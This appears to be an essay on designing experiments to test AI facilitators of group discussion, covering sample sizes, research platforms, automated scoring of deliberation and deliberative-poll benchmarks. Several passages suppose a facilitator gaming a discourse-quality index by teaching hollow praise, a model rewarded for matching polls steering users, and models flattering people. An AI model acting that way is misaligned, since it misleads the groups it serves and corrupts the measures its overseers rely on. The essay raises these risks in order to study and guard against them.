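On average, nudges raise the share from 30% to 40%, but they have no effect without a summary, perhaps because people forget the facts that the nudges bring out. An organisation that adopted only the nudges would therefore see no improvement. Detecting the extra benefit of combining two norms takes four times as many groups as detecting the average effect of one, if the two effects are the same size. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which combination they care about.

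Researchers can't vary every norm independently in the same experiment, because some norms conflict. For example, a facilitator can't both withhold every opinion and argue against the group's choice. Researchers also have to check the transcripts to see whether the model followed its instructions. The principles-based facilitator in the charity experiment seldom asked for reasons, so that experiment provides little evidence about the effect of asking for them. Testing the same norms on several models would help researchers tell whether a poor result comes from the norm or from a model that follows it badly.

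### How many groups?

The approximate number of groups in each condition, with and without the norm, is:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, expressed as Cohen's *d*. The difference between two averages, each over *n* groups, has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. A difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*.

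| Effect (*d*) | Groups per condition | Groups in total | People, in groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 | 2,352 |
| 0.3 | about 175 | 350 | 1,050 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 378 |

A *d* of 0.2 is roughly a rise from 40% to 50% in correct decisions, which most organisations would welcome. Few experiments so far could have reliably detected an effect of that size. With 70 groups per condition, Alsobay and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 31% to about 54%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise. They had chosen that number of groups to detect a change in the facts that people shared.

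Li and colleagues calculated that having about 130 groups per condition gave them a better than 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.30. The simple formula gives about 68%, although they also adjusted for members' starting opinions, which can make a comparison more precise.

The cost is manageable. Li and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions of about half an hour, so 2,352 participants would earn around $23,500 before bonuses. Researchers have to recruit more people than they need, because one person who leaves can spoil a group. Of the 1,465 people Li and colleagues recruited, 1,173 ended up in groups where everyone finished.

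Measuring more outcomes also produces more false alarms. If researchers test three useless norms on five independent outcomes, there is a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 results will look significant. Naming one main outcome for each norm in advance reduces that risk.

### Why each group counts once

These calculations count groups because people who have talked to one another no longer give independent answers. If the answers of *m* people in a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] people answering independently. For example, three people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 people, and a group whose members all give the same answer, which is a correlation of 1, counts as one person.

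The city experiment came close to that extreme, since 254 of its 281 groups were unanimous. Its 1,405 decision-makers therefore provided little more information about the decision than 281 people would have. Treating them as independent would shrink the standard error by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. Chance produces a difference of at least one standard error in about a third of experiments, but with the smaller standard error, it could seem to do so in only 1 in 40.

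The unit of analysis can be larger than a conversation. If residents in a written forum can read everyone's comments, one person's improved argument may influence hundreds of others, so the entire forum counts as one observation. Researchers can get more observations by assigning people to separate forums whose members can't read one another's comments.

### Platforms for live experiments

Until recently, an experiment like this needed custom software to bring strangers together at the same time and add a model to their chat. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform, built mostly at Google, that lets researchers do this without programming. A researcher assembles an experiment from ready-made stages, such as a survey, a timed chat and an election. Participants wait in a lobby until the researcher can place them in a suitable group, for example with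 someone who disagrees with them. The researcher can add an AI facilitator to the chat just by writing instructions for it.

In the platform's first year of public access, 88 researchers created 597 experiments, which 9,195 participants joined. One psychologist used it to run an election experiment with 250 groups of four and estimated that building the experiment elsewhere would have taken at least two or three months. Li and colleagues also used the platform for their study of private preparation.

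Deliberate Lab has its own conversational norms. Its models at first replied to nearly every message, so the developers added a field where a model must state whether it should respond. They also added a typing delay because faster models were dominating the chat. Researchers who compare norms need to report these settings, since a facilitator that types at human speed may work differently from one that replies instantly.

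The platform also lets researchers remove and replace someone who stops responding. This keeps the session going, but it could hide a harm if one norm irritates people so much that they leave. Counting departures for each condition would reveal this.

Alsobay and colleagues built the open-source platform GRAIL (Group-AI Interaction Laboratory) for the city experiment. They released it with 14,343 messages from the experiment, along with every request to GPT-4o and its replies. Other researchers can give a new facilitator an old transcript and see what it would have written at any point. They can't see how the group would have responded, so this method tests whether a model follows a norm but not whether the norm helps.

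*Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a newer platform that puts a whole experiment into one text file, including the random assignment, the model's instructions and the rules for when it speaks. Another laboratory can inspect the file and rerun the experiment. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that maintains Pairit. The large studies they report used pairs of people or person-AI pairs, so there is less evidence of how the platform works with groups. The file also doesn't preserve the model itself, so if the developer withdraws that model, the same instructions may produce a facilitator that behaves differently.

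### Scoring arguments by machine

An experiment with 784 groups produces far more messages than a few trained people can score, so researchers increasingly use language models. Gelauff and colleagues note that which qualities to score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, Frey, Puschmann and colleagues (2026) compared several open models and used the one with the best balance of accuracy and efficiency to score 64,223 German comments about climate change from the social network X. They measured classic qualities such as rationality and civility, as well as emotion and storytelling, which earlier automated studies had mostly neglected.

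Public speakers wrote more civil, rational and constructive comments than other users, and appealed more often to the common good. Other users were more negative, but they joked more and engaged more with one another. Which group deliberated better depends on how much weight we give reciprocity. A norm that made residents write like public speakers would raise their scores for civility and rationality, even if they stopped answering one another.

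Scores for reasoning can be less dependable than scores for manners. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six models score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the models agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for level of justification in the standard index, and 0.79 for respect and civility in a scoring scheme that a model had written from academic literature.

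In the chats that Li and colleagues studied, two models' scores for justification agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.82. But those models scored one short message at a time, while the parliamentary segments were up to 1,500 words long. Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2026) compared more than 50 automated measures and also found that performance depended strongly on the concept being measured. Newer methods generally did better, but performance varied widely even among similar models.

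Shizgal and colleagues also had a model write scoring schemes from the meetings themselves. The six models agreed with each other more when using these schemes (0.57–0.58 on average) than when using the standard index (0.40). But the new schemes had no category for the level of justification and included others such as procedural decorum, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out what is hard to judge. All the schemes tracked a separate measure of quality about equally well.

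A reliable score can still rise when the reasoning has not improved. Under the version of the Discourse Quality Index that Li and colleagues used, "I'd close the street" scores three points. "Tom's point about deliveries is a good one, but I'd close the street" scores seven, because it responds to Tom and praises a counterargument. Neither message gives a reason for closing the street. If a facilitator taught people to add this kind of praise and one message in 17 gained four points as a result, the average would rise by 0.23, the same increase Li and colleagues found in their experiment. There is no evidence that this happened there, but a facilitator trained to raise the index would have an incentive to teach it.

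Adding more groups can compensate for random scoring errors. If a group's score has a correlation of 0.7 with its true quality, a real effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.14, and the experiment needs 800 groups per condition instead of 392. If the scoring is biased towards polite phrases, however, a larger experiment won't correct it. Researchers need people to read a sample from every condition, without knowing which norm applied, and check whether the reasons are relevant and true.

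### Do people's reasons match their choices?

The Deliberative Reason Index measures how closely group members' agreement about the considerations matches their agreement about the policies. Members report their views on both in private, so the index is harder to raise with polite phrases. In a factorial experiment, researchers would calculate each group's change in the index and compare the changes in groups with and without a norm.

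This index is noisy for small groups, since three people form only three pairs, while five form ten. Somebody also has to write the list of considerations, and if the list leaves out disabled parking, the index can't show whether a group has understood why parking matters.

Most importantly, the index can't detect steering. Suppose a facilitator persuades all five residents that children's safety is the only thing that matters and that the street should therefore close. Every pair of residents then has a correlation of 1 on both ratings and rankings, so the gap is zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1. A group that reached the same view on its own would get the same score.

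### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) assesses whether a model's influence is healthy by comparing it with the influence of deliberative polls. It uses 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their opinions on some of these proposals, talked to one of six models, and gave their opinions again. Three quarters were assigned to discuss the proposals, and the rest to talk about travel.

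The experiment was factorial, crossing six models, 12 topics and the two kinds of conversation to give 144 combinations. Each policy combination had about 43 people and each travel combination about 14, but every comparison could use data from many combinations.

The policy conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The relationship was significant for proposals about American politics (*p* = 0.02) and AI chatbots (*p* = 0.01), but there was no sign of it among people who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion.

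In the polls, though, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while after the conversations with models it had hardly changed (+0.03). Individual opinions became more spread out after the conversations, but not significantly more than among people who had discussed travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter people where a human opponent would disagree, but they didn't test this.

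The yardstick is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on which policies are right. But any bias in the polls' briefings and agendas would also bias the yardstick, and a poll from 2019 may no longer reflect what informed people would think. The comparison is also of little use for judging how strongly a model should influence people. If a poll moved opinion on three proposals by +0.2, +0.5 and −0.3 points, a model that moved it by +0.6, +1.5 and −0.9 would match the pattern perfectly while having three times the influence.

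A model might also reach the poll's result by a worse method, such as presenting only one side's facts. The polls' results are public, so models may have learned them in training. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls. A model rewarded for matching them could learn to push users towards the known result, which would be steering even if the result were sensible. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences from the polls case by case, especially if the model's influence would benefit the company that made it.

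The benchmark is only a starting point for studying a norm about group discussion, because each person talked to a model alone. Researchers could have groups discuss the same proposals with an AI facilitator that either shares its opinions or withholds them. If participants' opinions move away from the poll's result only when the facilitator shares its own, the transcripts would be worth examining closely.

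### Simulated participants and AI delegates

Replacing the participants with language models would make these experiments much cheaper. Deliberate Lab already offers AI participants for trial runs, and Ju and Aral are developing a way to run simulated participants through the same file they would use with people. Simulated runs are useful for finding faulty instructions before paying anyone, but they are a poor way to estimate a norm's effects.

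The early models on Deliberate Lab, for example, answered almost everything. On the Stanford video platform, about one nudge in ten led a person to ask to speak within half a minute. A simulated participant that responds to every nudge would make nudging look more effective than it is. It may also never react to a public call-out as an embarrassed person would, or give up and leave.

Simulated groups may also start with too little disagreement, as Flechtner found when comparing AI agents with members of real assemblies. *Habermolt* reports something similar about AI delegates, which take part in discussions on behalf of real users. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with texts that have the same meaning scoring close to 1. The average was 0.745 when delegates wrote opinions from what they remembered about their users, and 0.649 when they wrote them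 after an interview with the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words.

Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Delegates that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, gave opinions that were just as similar. This suggests that the opinions partly reflect the models' own view of a topic. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and users who completed one may already have had more unusual views.

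Diverse opinions aren't necessarily accurate either. *Habermolt* cites a stricter standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who require a delegate to produce the same group outcome its user would have. They showed that specially trained models could come close to meeting this standard.

A simulation should replace people in experiments on norms only if it can predict how much each norm changes what real groups do. To test this fairly, researchers would record its predictions for several experiments before anyone publishes the results, since a model may have been trained on published ones. If the simulation correctly predicted both which norms succeed and which fail, researchers could rely on it to choose norms for a human trial.

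### Why not ask people what they like?

Developers often train a model to produce more replies like those people rate highly. This could unintentionally make an AI facilitator worse at helping groups decide. Suppose it can write "Thank you all, I've noted everybody's points" or "Ben, what would change your mind?" If people rate the thanks 4.4 out of 5 and the question 3.9, training will make the thanks more common, even if the question leads to better decisions.

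Participants in the charity experiment praised the facilitators for including everyone, although the facilitators hadn't made participation more equal. In the city experiment, participants tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just experienced, including none at all. If an organisation introduces a facilitator and then asks people whether they want to keep it, their answers may mostly reflect that they have got used to it.

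Hewitt and colleagues also found that people's ratings of a model were almost no guide to its influence on them. Participants rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 lower marks on most of these qualities, but the two models' effects on opinions did not differ significantly.

Ratings still matter, because people will switch off a facilitator they can't stand. Developers could require a minimum rating and then choose among the acceptable facilitators by how well groups using them perform on tasks with known answers. They would have to keep changing the tasks, or the model might learn to recognise the answers and push groups towards them.

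### From simulation to months of use

A sensible programme would begin with simulated groups and old transcripts. Researchers could run all eight versions of the facilitator on these thousands of times, checking that private nudges reach the quiet member and that a version without counterarguments never objects. They would then fix or drop any norm the model can't follow.

The factorial experiment with people comes next, and it should include a hidden profile task in which everyone starts out favouring the same wrong option, because GPT-4o failed to help in that case. Repeating the experiment on a political question would show whether the same norms affect the quality of argument and the treatment of minorities.

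Norms that pass earlier tests could then be tried on a platform that people already use for real decisions. The organisers would randomly assign rooms or meetings to different norms and publish beforehand which outcomes they plan to compare. Li and colleagues point out that everyone in their groups had prepared in the same way, whereas outside the laboratory only some people would prepare. A field trial could vary how many members of each group prepare with the chatbot, and test whether those who do also improve the others' arguments.

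Some harms are too small or too slow for any of these trials to detect. Suppose a facilitator shifts budget allocations by one percentage point, and allocations normally vary between groups with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting the shift would take about 3,500 groups with the facilitator and as many without. A laboratory is unlikely to run a trial that large, but a platform that hosts thousands of meetings a week could randomly select a few per cent to run without a facilitator and compare the decisions over several months.

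An assistant used in a hundred towns might lead them all to the same few competing ideas. Each town could still have a lively discussion, so measuring diversity only within towns would miss the loss of diversity across them. Monitoring should therefore also compare proposals between towns, and check whether towns with the assistant are becoming more alike than towns without it.

An organisation would have to remove the AI facilitator to measure whether groups have come to depend on it. Suppose that groups decide correctly 40% of the time without a facilitator and 50% with one. After six months, a random selection of the facilitated groups meets without it, alongside groups that never had one. If the groups that lost their facilitator score 45% and the others still score 40%, members of the first set have probably learned to ask one another better questions. If the groups that lost their facilitator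 score 32% instead, their members may have stopped asking questions because the software always did it for them.
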